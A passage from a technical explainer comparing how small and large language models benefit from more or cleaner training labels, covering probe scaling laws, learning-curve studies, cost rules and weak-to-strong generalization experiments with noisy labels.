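Both patterns of gains can also occur under the formula, because which model gains more from a new batch of labels depends on how far along its curve each one already is. The first 1,000 labels cut the large model's error by 0.32 and the small model's by 0.06. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels cuts the large model's error by 0.015 and the small model's by 0.09.

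The measured results were even more lopsided than the formula predicted. The table shows how many labels the probes needed to reach a given error.

| Parameters (billions) | True or false, error 0.20 | Harmful requests, error 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 310,000 | 560,000 |
| 1.5 | 11,000 | 7,100 |
| 3 | 3,100 | 1,400 |
| 7 | 6,200 | 920 |
| 14 | 2,100 | 460 |
| 32 | 4,700 | 350 |
| 72 | 480 | 120 |

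On true and false statements, the 3-billion-parameter model needed half as many labels as the 7-billion-parameter one. If both had 4,000 labels, the smaller model would have had the lower error, which counts as a real reversal under (c). The same happened with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. The scaling law can't reproduce these reversals because it assumes that error falls with size, and its predictions for this task were off by 0.03 on average and by 0.115 at worst. The reversals are between neighbouring sizes, though, and over the whole range larger models do much better.

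Doubling model size also had different effects across families, lowering the floor by 24% in Qwen3.5 but by only 7% in Ministral-3. As a result, a newer small model can compete with an older large one. With 1,000 labels, the fitted constants give a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 an error of about 0.11 on true and false statements, compared with 0.18 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The older model's measured error is closer to 0.14, so the newer model's lead is probably smaller than the fitted constants imply. With 100,000 labels, the two models have about the same error.

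"Unlimited" again goes beyond the evidence, because the floor is the error at a million labels, and the smallest model's error may have still been falling slowly. But in 80 of 84 cases, Wu and Wei's fitted floors correctly predicted whether each of the seven Qwen2.5 models could get below an error of 0.15 or 0.10 on each task with a million labels.

Nobody has tested whether Wu and Wei's law applies to fine-tuning. A probe can only pick out distinctions that the frozen model already makes, but fine-tuning could teach a small model some of the distinctions it lacks, which would lower its floor. The results of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. On all three of their tasks, a smaller model needed the fewest extra labels when training could change every parameter and the most when it could change almost none. A probe is close to the second case, so the law probably overstates how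 hard it is for a fully fine-tuned small model to catch up.

### Choosing between more labels and a larger model

Even when a small model could reach the target, moving to the next size may be cheaper. Wu and Wei turn their law into a rule for making this choice before anyone trains a probe on the larger model:

1. Fit the law to the smaller models, using the labels already at hand.
2. Solve it for the number of labels the current model needs to reach the target error.
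3. Solve it again for the next size up.
4. Put a price on both options and choose the cheaper one.

As the price, they multiply parameters by labels, which approximates the computation needed to run all the training examples through the model. In their worked example, a team has Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, each with 10,000 labels for the true-or-false task, and wants an error of 0.13. The law predicts an error of 0.14 for the 7-billion-parameter model and gives these costs for reaching the target:

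| Model | Labels needed | Parameters (billions) × labels |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14,900 | 113,000 |
| 14 billion | 7,230 | 107,000 |

The rule favours the larger model by about 6%, and the measurements favour it more strongly, because the 7-billion-parameter model needed about 16,000 labels just to get down to 0.15.

Wu and Wei then tested the rule on 45 choices in which both options could reach the target and one cost at least twice as much as the other. The table shows how often each method picked the cheaper option.

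| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Wu and Wei's law | 73% |
| Move up once the current model's curve has flattened | 58% |
| An older law in which size and data interact | 44% |
| Extend the current model's own curve | 40% |
| Additive law | 38% |

The additive law did no better here than a coin toss, which would get about half the cases right. This is further evidence against carrying it over from pretraining, though there are only 45 cases and many involve the same models. Even with a 73% success rate, the team would pay at least double in about one case in four.

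For most buyers, parameters times labels is the wrong measure of cost, because it leaves out what people charge for labelling and what the model costs to run afterwards. Wu and Wei note that using a different measure changes only the fourth step, so a buyer can keep the first three and then calculate, as in the earlier email example, how many texts the model must process before the extra labels pay for themselves.

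Suppose labels again cost 50 cents each and the 14-billion-parameter model costs a hundredth of a cent more per text than the 7-billion-parameter model. The team already has 10,000 labels, more than the larger model needs, so switching to it requires no new ones. Staying with the smaller model requires 4,900 more labels, which cost $2,450 and pay for themselves only after 24.5 million texts. If a larger model could write equally good labels for a cent each, they would pay for themselves after 490,000 texts.

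## Do gains shrink faster for smaller models?

People often say that each new batch of labels helps a small or distilled model less than a large one, because the smaller model stops learning sooner. Wu and Wei's law for probes implies roughly the reverse, because larger models need fewer labels to get close to their floors. Some published learning curves support the common claim and others contradict it, partly because it can mean three different things.

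### Three versions of the claim

- Smaller gains: at the same number of labels, a doubling raises the small model's score by less.
- Earlier plateau: the small model's curve goes flat after fewer labels.
- Lower plateau: the small model's curve goes flat at a lower score.

A model can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. If the error follows a·n^(−b) + c, going from n labels to 2n reduces it by

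gain = a·n^(−b) · (1 − 2^(−b))

The floor c has dropped out, so the size of the gains tells us nothing about where the curve will end. The formulas for the invented email example give:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from doubling 1,000 labels | 3.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Labels after which a doubling adds less than one point | 12,400 | 3,100 |
| Accuracy the curve approaches | 88% | 92% |

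The small model levels off at a lower score than the large one, but it keeps improving with more labels for longer. An office that saw only its plateau near 88% might wrongly conclude that extra labels had stopped helping it sooner.

Each version also matters for a different decision. If the small model has a lower plateau, labels alone can't lift it above a large model that has plenty of them. If it plateaus earlier, the office can stop paying for its labels sooner. The size of each model's gains shows whether the next batch of labels, given to both, will widen or narrow the gap between them.

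### Where small models levelled off first

The clearest support for the claim comes from *OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which trained models for the difficult task of operating scientific software, such as a program for viewing molecules. Each training sample pairs the state of the screen with the next action, and stronger models such as GPT-5.6 Sol supplied most of the actions. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on growing shares of 54,938 samples.

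All three models improved a great deal with the first batch of samples. As the training data approached the full amount, the 4-billion-parameter model had almost stopped improving, while the other two were still getting better. The largest model completed 36.5% of the test tasks after training on 10,000 samples and 64.1% after training on the full set. With the full set, the 9-billion-parameter model reached about 50% and the 4-billion-parameter model about 44%. All three versions of the claim therefore hold here, at least at the upper end of the range. However, the published margin of 0.7 points for the largest model comes from testing it three times, so it doesn't show how much the result would differ after a second training run.

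*Neurograf v1* (2026), which presents a family of Romanian language models, reports a similar result. The developers fine-tuned models with 1.5, 3.2 and 6 billion parameters on the same examples in the same order, and found that the larger models gained additional benefit as training went on. But they measured the loss on the training examples themselves, so the result may not hold for new text.

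Lucca's email study tested the claim more directly. Lucca pre-registered it, which means publishing the predictions before training any of the models. One prediction was that accuracy at naming an email's type would level off at 300 to 400 labels. Lucca then fine-tuned two sizes of Tev1, a model built to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, and averaged two runs for each number of labels. (The larger model skipped some of the steps.)

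| Labels | Accuracy, 0.8 billion | Accuracy, 4 billion | Macro-F1, 0.8 billion | Macro-F1, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 26.3 | 42.2 |
| 300 | 77.8 | – | 45.8 | – |
| 400 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 44.2 | 53.6 |
| 587 | 74.1 | 76.7 | 44.6 | 58.1 |

As predicted, the small model's accuracy rose only 0.7 points between 300 and 400 labels and then fell 4.4. The larger model's accuracy also fell, by 1.1 points, but its macro-F1 kept rising. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the email types, so rare types count as much as common ones. The larger model's lead over a simple logistic regression grew from 2.6 to 3.3 points, but only because the logistic regression lost even more accuracy.

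These differences are too small to support a conclusion. With 135 test emails, the 95% interval around an accuracy is about 15 points wide. For the logistic regression with all 587 labels, the interval is 65.3% to 80.1%, and every accuracy in the table falls inside it. The macro-F1 scores depend heavily on rare types, and the test set had only one offer email and two spam emails.

Two of Lucca's other results are also evidence against blaming the small model's size. When the models answered three yes-or-no questions about each email, such as whether it needed a reply, the average accuracy of both sizes was still rising between 400 and 587 labels. In a preliminary study of the same inbox, a larger model showed the same rise and fall. This general-purpose Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters peaked at 75.8% with 300 labels and fell to 73.4% with all of them.

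Three other studies compare a pretrained model with a much simpler classifier. *Automatic detection of procedural knowledge in robotic-assisted surgical texts* found that FastText, a simple word-based method, levelled off at about 800 sentences, while ClinicalBERT was still improving. *When BERT meets Bilbo* found that BERT improved fastest as the number of training documents grew. In *SeaAlert* (2026), which sorts maritime distress messages by severity, logistic regression and RoBERTa both levelled off at about half of the training data, but logistic regression did so at a lower macro-F1 score (about 0.70, compared with 0.73 to 0.74). The models in all three studies differ in kind as well as in size, so the results are only a rough guide to what happens when a language model gets smaller.

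### Where small models kept improving

In a legal search task, the smaller of two models gained far more from extra labels. Smywiński-Pohl, Libal and colleagues (2025), in *Are Manual Annotations Necessary for Statutory Interpretations Retrieval?*, trained models to find sentences in court judgments that explain a legal concept, such as "vehicle". Law students had graded more than 27,000 sentences for 42 concepts. The team fine-tuned two sizes of DeBERTa on up to 100 random sentences per concept, then up to 200, and so on. The scores below are NDCG@10, which compares the ten sentences a model ranks highest with the best possible ten (1 is perfect).

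| Sentences per concept, at most | Base (184 million parameters) | Large (435 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.422 | 0.733 |
| 500 | 0.496 | 0.773 |
| 1,000 | 0.548 | 0.779 |
| All | 0.681 | 0.790 |

Going from 500 to 1,000 sentences per concept added 0.052 to the base model's score and 0.006 to the large model's. The base model therefore plateaued later, if at all. But even with every label in the dataset, it scored lower than the large model did with 100 sentences per concept.

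The large model's curve was less smooth than it looks from these four rows. Its score, averaged over 20 training runs at each size, dropped to about 0.74 at 600, 700 and 900 sentences. Scores varied widely between runs at some of these sizes, so a few failed runs could have pulled down the averages.

An older experiment found a similar pattern in distilled models. In *Understanding BERT Rankers Under Distillation*, Gao, Dai and Callan (2020) distilled the 12-layer BERT-base into a 6-layer model and a narrower 4-layer one. The 6-layer model has the same depth and width as DistilBERT, so its learning curve is a reasonable guide to DistilBERT's. They then trained both models to rank search results, on between 10,000 and 10 million query-passage pairs. In one version the models learned from labels alone, and in the other a BERT ranker acted as teacher.

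The table shows the best scores, measured by MRR@10. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to 1/10 if it is tenth. BERT-base averaged 0.353.

| | Labels alone | BERT as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 0.356 | 0.360 |
| 4 layers | 0.332 | 0.350 |

The 6-layer model came within 5% of BERT after about 1 million pairs, or roughly 100,000 according to another passage in the paper. The 4-layer model needed about 5 million pairs to get that close. It seems to have needed the teacher too, since its best score from labels alone was 6% below BERT's. So the smaller model plateaued later and, without a teacher, at a clearly lower score.

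Gao and colleagues suggest that heavier compression destroys more of the general language knowledge that BERT acquired in pretraining, so the smaller model has to learn more from the task data. Their evidence is coarse because they tested only five amounts of data, most of them separated by a factor of ten.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) give an example of the opposite case, a model that has less left to learn, in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned LLaMA and LLaMA 2 models on between one thirty-second and all of the training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Above about an eighth of the training set, each doubling of the data added a roughly constant number of points, and the better the pretrained model, the fewer points each doubling added. Model quality depended on the amount of pretraining as well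 as size, and LLaMA 2 models had more pretraining than LLaMA models of the same size.

*Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides some evidence from prompting. It varied the number of labelled examples in the prompt for DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and models distilled from it, on a task with five grades of sentiment. The F1 score of a distilled 14-billion-parameter model rose from 62.2 with the fewest examples to 77.2 with the most, while that of the full R1 rose from 78.3 to 83.4. But the full model had peaked at 91.4 with 30 examples. Measured from the fewest examples to each model's peak, the gains are much closer, at 16.9 points for the distilled model and 13.1 for the full one. Fine-tuning might also give a different result.

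Other studies found that smaller students gained more or that size made little difference. *Distilling Fine-grained Sentiment Understanding from Large Language Models* (2024) reports that its training data helped larger student models less. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trained several models to predict how groups of people answer survey questions. With a quarter of the data, the models made 72% to 78% of their total improvement, and the rate of improvement seemed to depend on the data and the task rather than the model. Similarly, tripling the examples in O'Neill and colleagues' customer datasets cut the loss by nearly the same percentage at three model sizes.

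These results may differ because a small model has more left to learn but less capacity to learn it. Having more to learn may matter more on a task like ranking sentences, where the small model slowly catches up, while limited capacity may matter more on a long, difficult task such as operating scientific software. Kirstain and colleagues' results on extractive questions fit this idea, since the middle-sized T5-L gained more between 32 and 2,048 labels than either the smallest model or T5-XL. But nobody has tested the explanation directly, and some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure gains.

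### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a model that starts high has less room to improve. Suppose extra labels raise a small model's accuracy from 70% to 80% and a large one's from 90% to 93.3%. The small model gained three times as many points, but both models' error rates fell by a third, from 30% to 20% and from 10% to 6.7%.

The table uses results from Yuan and colleagues to compare each model's accuracy when prompted with eight examples and after fine-tuning on the whole training set. The last column is the gain in accuracy divided by the error before fine-tuning.

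| Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 11.0 | 35.9 | 24.9 | 28% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 14.6 | 41.6 | 27.0 | 32% |
| LLaMA 13B | 17.8 | 43.0 | 25.2 | 31% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 28.7 | 50.0 | 21.3 | 30% |
| LLaMA 33B | 35.6 | 54.6 | 19.0 | 30% |

The largest model gained the fewest points, but its errors fell by about the same proportion as the other models' did. These figures cover the whole step from prompting to fine-tuning, so they don't prove that the gains per doubling would also even out.

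Points are the useful measure for an office that pays for every misfiled email, because a ten-point gain means a hundred fewer mistakes per thousand emails for either model. The share of errors removed is also useful to someone who wants to know whether size affects how well a model learns. The legal result holds on both measures. When the labelled data grew from 100 sentences per concept to the full set, the base model closed 45% of its distance from a perfect score and the large model closed 21%.

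Disagreement between annotators lowers the highest score a model can reach. In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama matched a second human annotator after training on 43 to 100 reports, depending on the report type. If a smaller model needed 500 reports to match that annotator, its performance would level off later than the larger model's, but at about the same score.

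Whether a curve looks flat also depends on how added data is measured. Lucca counted a curve as flat once 100 further labels added less than one point, but 100 more labels double a set of 100 and enlarge a set of 400 by only a quarter. Suppose a model gains 3 points from every doubling, in line with the rule of thumb in OpenAI's guide. With n labels already in use, the next 100 add 3·log₂(1 + 100/n) points, which falls below one point at about 385 labels. By Lucca's definition the model has then reached a plateau, even though each doubling still adds 3 points.

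A model's quality scores can improve even as its loss gets worse. When O'Neill and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models repeatedly on the same 5,000 examples, the loss on new examples was lowest after about two passes and then rose, but the quality scores held steady or kept improving through eight passes. A researcher who looked only at the loss would conclude that the model had overfitted, even though a customer might prefer the later version.

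### Redundant examples

A flat curve can also mean that the new examples repeat the old ones. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 400 models and identified redundant data as a major cause of slowing improvement.

Yuan and colleagues found a case where redundancy made a large model seem to have finished learning. They had each fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to every training problem and kept one correct solution for each distinct set of equations. They then added these solutions to the training data and fine-tuned the original model again.

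| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 33B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions per problem | 53.3 | 88.7 |
| Different solutions per problem | 5.25 | 2.78 |
| Accuracy before | 35.9 | 54.6 |
| Accuracy after | 41.7 | 54.5 |

The larger model solved more problems correctly but kept writing the same solutions, so it had little new to learn from. Its accuracy improved when the team trained it on a more varied collection written by the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. For the other models, keeping duplicate solutions gave about the same accuracy as removing them.

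Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues found that the choice of examples affected their smaller model more than their larger one. They repeated the experiment but replaced the random sentences with those that an already trained model ranked as most useful. With up to 1,000 of these per concept, the base model scored 0.679, compared with 0.548 for random sentences and 0.681 for the full dataset. The large model rose only from 0.779 to 0.791. The base model therefore improved slowly on random sentences because of which sentences it saw as well as how many. This is a best case, because the ranking model was trained on a large set of labels that a new project would not have.

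Most offices also have redundant labelled data. If half of the 4,000 labelled emails are copies of the same few newsletters, the second 2,000 may improve a model of any size very little.

### Training settings and overfitting

A badly chosen learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, can reduce accuracy more than a shortage of labels. In the study of clinical reports, the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached an accuracy of 89.3% with a learning rate of 0.0001, but 80.3% with 0.00001 and only 5.0% with 0.001. Yet O'Neill and colleagues, who also used LoRA, found that 0.001 was the best rate for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

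When O'Neill and colleagues tripled the learning rate to 0.003, mainly the larger models became unstable. Someone who tuned the rate on a small model and reused it for a large one could therefore see the large model's curve flatten or collapse. The best rate also rose with the amount of text in the training set, by a factor of about 2.6 for ten times the text under full fine-tuning. That comparison was between different datasets, but if it also holds as one dataset grows, a rate tuned on 500 labels would be too low for 5,000 and would make the later gains look smaller.

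Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues trained both model sizes with the same settings, including five passes through the data, so ten times the labels also meant ten times the training steps. Part of the base model's improvement may have come from the longer training, and it might have scored higher on few labels with more passes.

Too many passes cause the opposite problem, overfitting. With 5,000 examples, O'Neill and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model's loss rose faster than the 8-billion-parameter models' once training went past its best point. They suggest the smaller model exhausts the data sooner. But larger models deteriorated more in the study of over-memorization, so the effect of size on overfitting is unsettled.

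Larger models' scores can also peak and then fall as training examples are added. In *SynthEHR-eviction*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to recognise a patient's eviction status from clinical notes. The macro-F1 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 0.748 with 200 examples to 0.912 with 5,000, then fell to 0.850 with 10,000. Yao and colleagues attribute such falls to overfitting, though chance may have contributed, since their eviction test contained only 308 notes. On a related task with categories such as homelessness and lack of food, the same model peaked at about 3,000 examples. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was also among the models that got worse with more examples in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*.

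Researchers usually guard against overfitting by stopping training when the score on a separate validation set gets worse. This is unreliable with few labels, because the validation set is small. Lucca reserved a tenth of each batch for validation, so about five emails determined when to stop training the models given 50 labels.

### How to run a fair test

A test of whether small models gain less needs at least two model sizes and two amounts of data. If S(n) is the small model's score with n labels and L(n) is the large model's, the quantity to measure is

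difference in gains = [L(2n) − L(n)] − [S(2n) − S(n)]

In the legal study, the large model's score rose by 0.006 and the small model's by 0.052 when the training data doubled from 500 to 1,000 sentences per concept, so the small model gained 0.046 more. In the email study, both models got worse when the number of labels rose from 400 to 587, which is less than a doubling. The large model lost 1.1 points and the small one lost 4.4. The 3.3-point difference in favour of the large model amounts to between four and five of the 135 test emails.

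With more sizes and amounts, researchers can fit a trend to the whole grid. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) did this for models pretrained on brain scans and found that larger models gained more from extra data. The same method would work for labels, with these precautions:

1. Choose sizes from one model family. In the DeepSeek-R1 study, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters, based on Qwen2.5, beat one with 70 billion based on Llama by 6.7 points, so a comparison across families can easily hide the effect of size.
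2. Remove near-duplicates, then draw sets of labels that double each time. Each set should contain the previous one, and every model should get the same sets.
3. Tune the learning rate separately for each size and, if possible, for each amount of data. This need not take many runs. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) used six for each combination of task and model, with models ranging from DistilRoBERTa to the 750-million-parameter DeBERTa-XLarge.
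4. Separate the effect of more labels from that of longer training. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) did so by giving every run 15,000 training steps, so that smaller sets simply repeated more often. It compared BERT with PIXEL, a model that reads text as an image. Going from 2,000 to 24,000 examples of film-review sentiment raised PIXEL's score by 12.0 points and BERT's only modestly, and longer training could not explain the difference.
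5. Train each combination several times with different random seeds, and report the spread as well as the average.
6. Before starting, define a plateau in terms of doublings, and report both points and the share of errors removed.

The test set also has to be large enough. The 95% interval around an accuracy p measured on N emails is about ±1.96·√(p(1 − p)/N). At 75% accuracy, that is ±7.3 points with 135 emails and ±1.5 points with about 3,200. The difference in gains combines four accuracies, so it is usually less certain than any one of them. Testing both models on the same emails helps, because an unusually hard set lowers all four scores together.

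An office with 4,000 labelled emails can run a reduced version. It could set aside 1,000 for testing, then fine-tune a small and a large model on 1,500 of the rest and on all 3,000, with five seeds for each combination. That takes 20 runs plus some tuning. If the small model gains three points from the doubling and the large one gains one, another doubling will probably narrow the gap. Whether the gap would ever close depends on the two models' floors, which can't be estimated from only two points on each curve.

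## Can better labels make up for a smaller model?

An office can also spend its data budget on correcting the labels it already has. In the invented email example, a small model trained on clean labels scored two points higher than a large model trained with one in five labels wrong. A buyer faces this choice, comparison (d), when the budget covers either checking the labels for a small model or training a large model on the labels as they are.

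In real experiments the large model usually wins this comparison, and it takes very bad labels to change the result.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

The most useful experiments had a different purpose. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They let a small model stand in for the human supervisor and a large model for the more capable system:

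1. Fine-tune the small (weak) model on true labels and test it. Its score is the weak performance.
2. Have the small model label new examples, then fine-tune the large (strong) model on those labels, mistakes included. The large model's score is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Fine-tune the large model on true labels. This score is the strong ceiling.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the large model in step 2 outperforms the small model that taught it. Burns and colleagues measure it by the performance gap recovered:

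PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used GPT-2, from 2019, as the small model and Qwen-14B, with 14 billion parameters, as the large one. The models judged whether a proposed answer to a science question from the SciQ dataset was correct. GPT-2 scored 64.7% after training on true labels. Qwen-14B scored 77.9% after training on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% after training on true ones. The PGR is therefore (77.9 − 64.7) / (93.4 − 64.7) = 13.2 / 28.7, or about 46%.

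Steps 1 and 2 form comparison (d), since the small model is trained on true labels and the large one on flawed labels. A PGR above 0 means that the large model outperforms the small one, though if the PGR is below 100%, better labels would still have improved the large model.

Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The large model beat its supervisor in almost every pairing, but by very different margins:

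| Task | PGR | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling (predicting which chatbot reply people prefer) | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low |

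The language results may be too favourable. Burns and colleagues point out that the pretraining text probably contained questions much like the test questions, so the large models had less to learn from the labels.

The source of the labels is another reason not to conclude from a positive PGR that the large model is generally better. The small model wrote them, so they were about as accurate as the small model itself. An office's labels come from elsewhere and may contain many more mistakes than a well-trained small model would make.

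### How bad the labels have to be

Lang and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen-1.8B as the weak model. They don't compare the two sets of results this way, but together the results show what happens when the large model's labels are worse than the small model's own answers. BoolQ and CosmosQA both involve questions about a passage. All scores are accuracies on yes-or-no judgements, so guessing gets 50%.

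| Test | Qwen-1.8B, true labels | Qwen-14B, GPT-2's labels | Qwen-14B, Qwen-1.8B's labels | Qwen-14B, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 83.8 | 77.9 | 88.1 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 78.9 | 65.9 | 80.9 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 79.1 | 72.0 | 81.4 | 89.7 |

With GPT-2's labels, Qwen-14B scored 6 to 13 points lower on all three tests than a model about an eighth of its size. This counts as a win for the smaller model under (d). Both models trained on similar numbers of examples from the same datasets.

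The table also gives a rough estimate of how accurate the large model's labels must be for it to match the small one. Going by test scores, GPT-2's SciQ labels were 64.7% right and Qwen-1.8B's were 83.8% right. The better labels raised Qwen-14B's score by 10.2 points, and it needed 5.9 of those points to match Qwen-1.8B. If the score rises linearly with label accuracy, the two models drew level when the labels were 64.7 + 19.1 × 5.9/10.2 ≈ 76% right. The same calculation gives 77% for BoolQ and 76% for CosmosQA. So the small model scored higher when more than roughly a quarter of the large model's labels were wrong. These estimates rest on only two data points per test, and their close agreement may be luck.

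In Preply's result, a smaller model with curated annotations beat a larger model with raw ones. This fits the estimate above, since about a third of the annotations GPT-5.4 produced when prompted were wrong on the harder test.

The break-even point can be much lower on other tasks. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used an untuned Qwen3-0.6B to label multiple-choice questions about science and everyday life. It got only 52.6% of the test questions right. They then fine-tuned larger Qwen3 models on either these labels or as many true ones. Each row below compares a model trained on true labels with the next size up.

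| Smaller model, true labels | Larger model, flawed labels | Larger model, untuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion: 61.9 | 1.7 billion: 74.0 | 69.1 |
| 1.7 billion: 74.8 | 4 billion: 78.5 | 72.0 |
| 4 billion: 80.6 | 8 billion: 83.8 | 77.3 |
| 8 billion: 85.2 | 14 billion: 86.0 | 79.4 |

The larger model won every time, although nearly half of its labels were probably wrong. In the first row, it would have won without any fine-tuning.

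The number of options may be part of the explanation. If a labeller choosing among four answers is right 53% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly, it picks each wrong answer about 16% of the time, so the right one is still more than three times as common as any other. With two options and 65% accuracy, the right answer is less than twice as common as the wrong one. The larger Qwen3 models could also answer most of the questions before fine-tuning, whereas Lang and colleagues gave each model a new output layer, which had to learn from the labels what "correct" meant.

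### Why a model can outperform its labels

A large model trained on flawed labels could simply learn to reproduce the flaws. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed mathematically why it may not. They assume that the student keeps its pretrained representation of the input fixed and trains only a simple final layer, and that this layer could represent the true answers. They measure error as the average squared difference between two sets of outputs. The misfit is the difference between the student's outputs after training and the labels it trained on. Their theorem is

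student's error ≤ labels' error − misfit

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Training moves the student as close to the labels as it can get. The student doesn't learn the part of the labels' error that lies at right angles to the set of points it can reach, and this part is the misfit.

Suppose two labellers make mistakes with two components, one that the student can reproduce and one that it can't:

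| | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|
| Component the student can reproduce | 1 | 3 |
| Component it cannot reproduce | 3 | 1 |
| Labels' error | 1² + 3² = 10 | 3² + 1² = 10 |
| Misfit | 9 | 1 |
| Student's error | 1 | 9 |

The labellers are equally accurate, but A's labels produce a far better student model. A might be an office worker who sometimes clicks the wrong category by accident, while B might be one who files everything from one supplier under "spam", a mistake that a model can easily learn.

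Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, extend this reasoning to several labellers at once, again for squared error and simple learners. They prove that weighting labellers by their own errors can be far from the best choice for the student. They also construct two situations in which the unlabelled data and the labellers' answers are identical, but the student should rely more on a different labeller in each. An office in that position needs some emails whose correct category it knows, because checking how often its labellers agree can't show it whom to trust.

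In experiments on artificial data and on predicting the properties of molecules, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain was almost equal to the misfit. Their theorem doesn't cover students that can change all their parameters, or classification tasks such as sorting email. They also found that when data for learning the representation were scarce, a two-layer network learned a better one than an eight-layer network, and the deeper network lost accuracy by training on the shallower one's labels. A student's strength therefore comes from the quality of its pretraining, which usually, but not always, improves with size.

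Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. But students copied more mistakes as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have added about 15 percentage points to the performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks, but finding the peak requires true labels.

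Burns and colleagues expect that a model trained in the ordinary way on unlimited weak labels would imitate the labeller perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Collecting more labels may therefore not make up for poor ones. Accidental mistakes tend to cancel out as the dataset grows, but a labeller's consistent mistakes become easier to learn.

### Learning what the labeller can't see

Misfit explains how a student avoids some of the labeller's mistakes. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, suggest how the student learns to handle examples that the labeller can't. They distinguish easy patterns, which both models can use, from hard patterns, which only the larger student can use.

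A small model can correctly label invoices that have the word "invoice" in the subject line. Other invoices mention only an amount and a date, which makes them harder to recognise. Many emails have all three. A large model trained on the small model's labels for these emails can learn that an amount and a date also indicate an invoice, and can then recognise invoices that lack the word. Emails with only an amount and a date are less useful for training because the small model labels them unreliably.

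Shin and colleagues call the share of such examples the overlap density. To estimate it, they set aside the examples on which the small model has low confidence, which probably contain only the hard pattern. They then count the remaining examples that most resemble the ones set aside. They tested the idea with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 as labeller and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as student, training only a linear layer on top of Llama. The student generally did better as the overlap density rose.

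But with very little overlap, the student could score below its own labeller. With more overlap, it matched or slightly beat the labeller, and with a great deal of overlap it approached the score it would have reached on true labels. Real emails won't divide so neatly into easy and hard patterns, and the method for finding overlaps also makes mistakes. Still, the theory suggests why equally accurate labels could work well on one dataset and badly on another.

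### Using only the good labels

If the harm comes from particular labels, removing or overruling them should help. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

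The same technique can also reduce accuracy, because a student that starts out wrong can become more confident in its mistakes. When Lang and colleagues applied it to BoolQ with GPT-2's labels, Qwen-14B scored 62.2%, compared with 65.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 64.9% for GPT-2, giving a PGR of −11%.

Their own method trains the large model to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If it probably can, the model is trained on its own answer. Otherwise, it is trained on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as labeller, this raised Qwen-14B to 83.3% on SciQ, 68.6% on BoolQ and 75.1% on CosmosQA. Qwen-1.8B with true labels still scored higher on all three, though by only half a point on SciQ.

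Uzunoğlu and colleagues came closer to removing the disadvantage of flawed labels. They trained a small network, the trust function, to estimate from the labelling model's internal activity whether each label is right. They then kept only the labels it rated most likely to be right, of which about 98% were correct in the multiple-choice experiments. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 87.1 when trained on these labels and 87.0 when trained on an equal number of true ones. Of the eight student models, five showed no significant difference between filtered and true labels, one did better with the filtered labels and two did better with the true ones.

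Training the trust function requires true labels, but they can come from a different dataset. For example, an office might train one on a public collection of sorted messages. However, the method worked less well when the new task had a different format, such as chess puzzles instead of multiple-choice questions.

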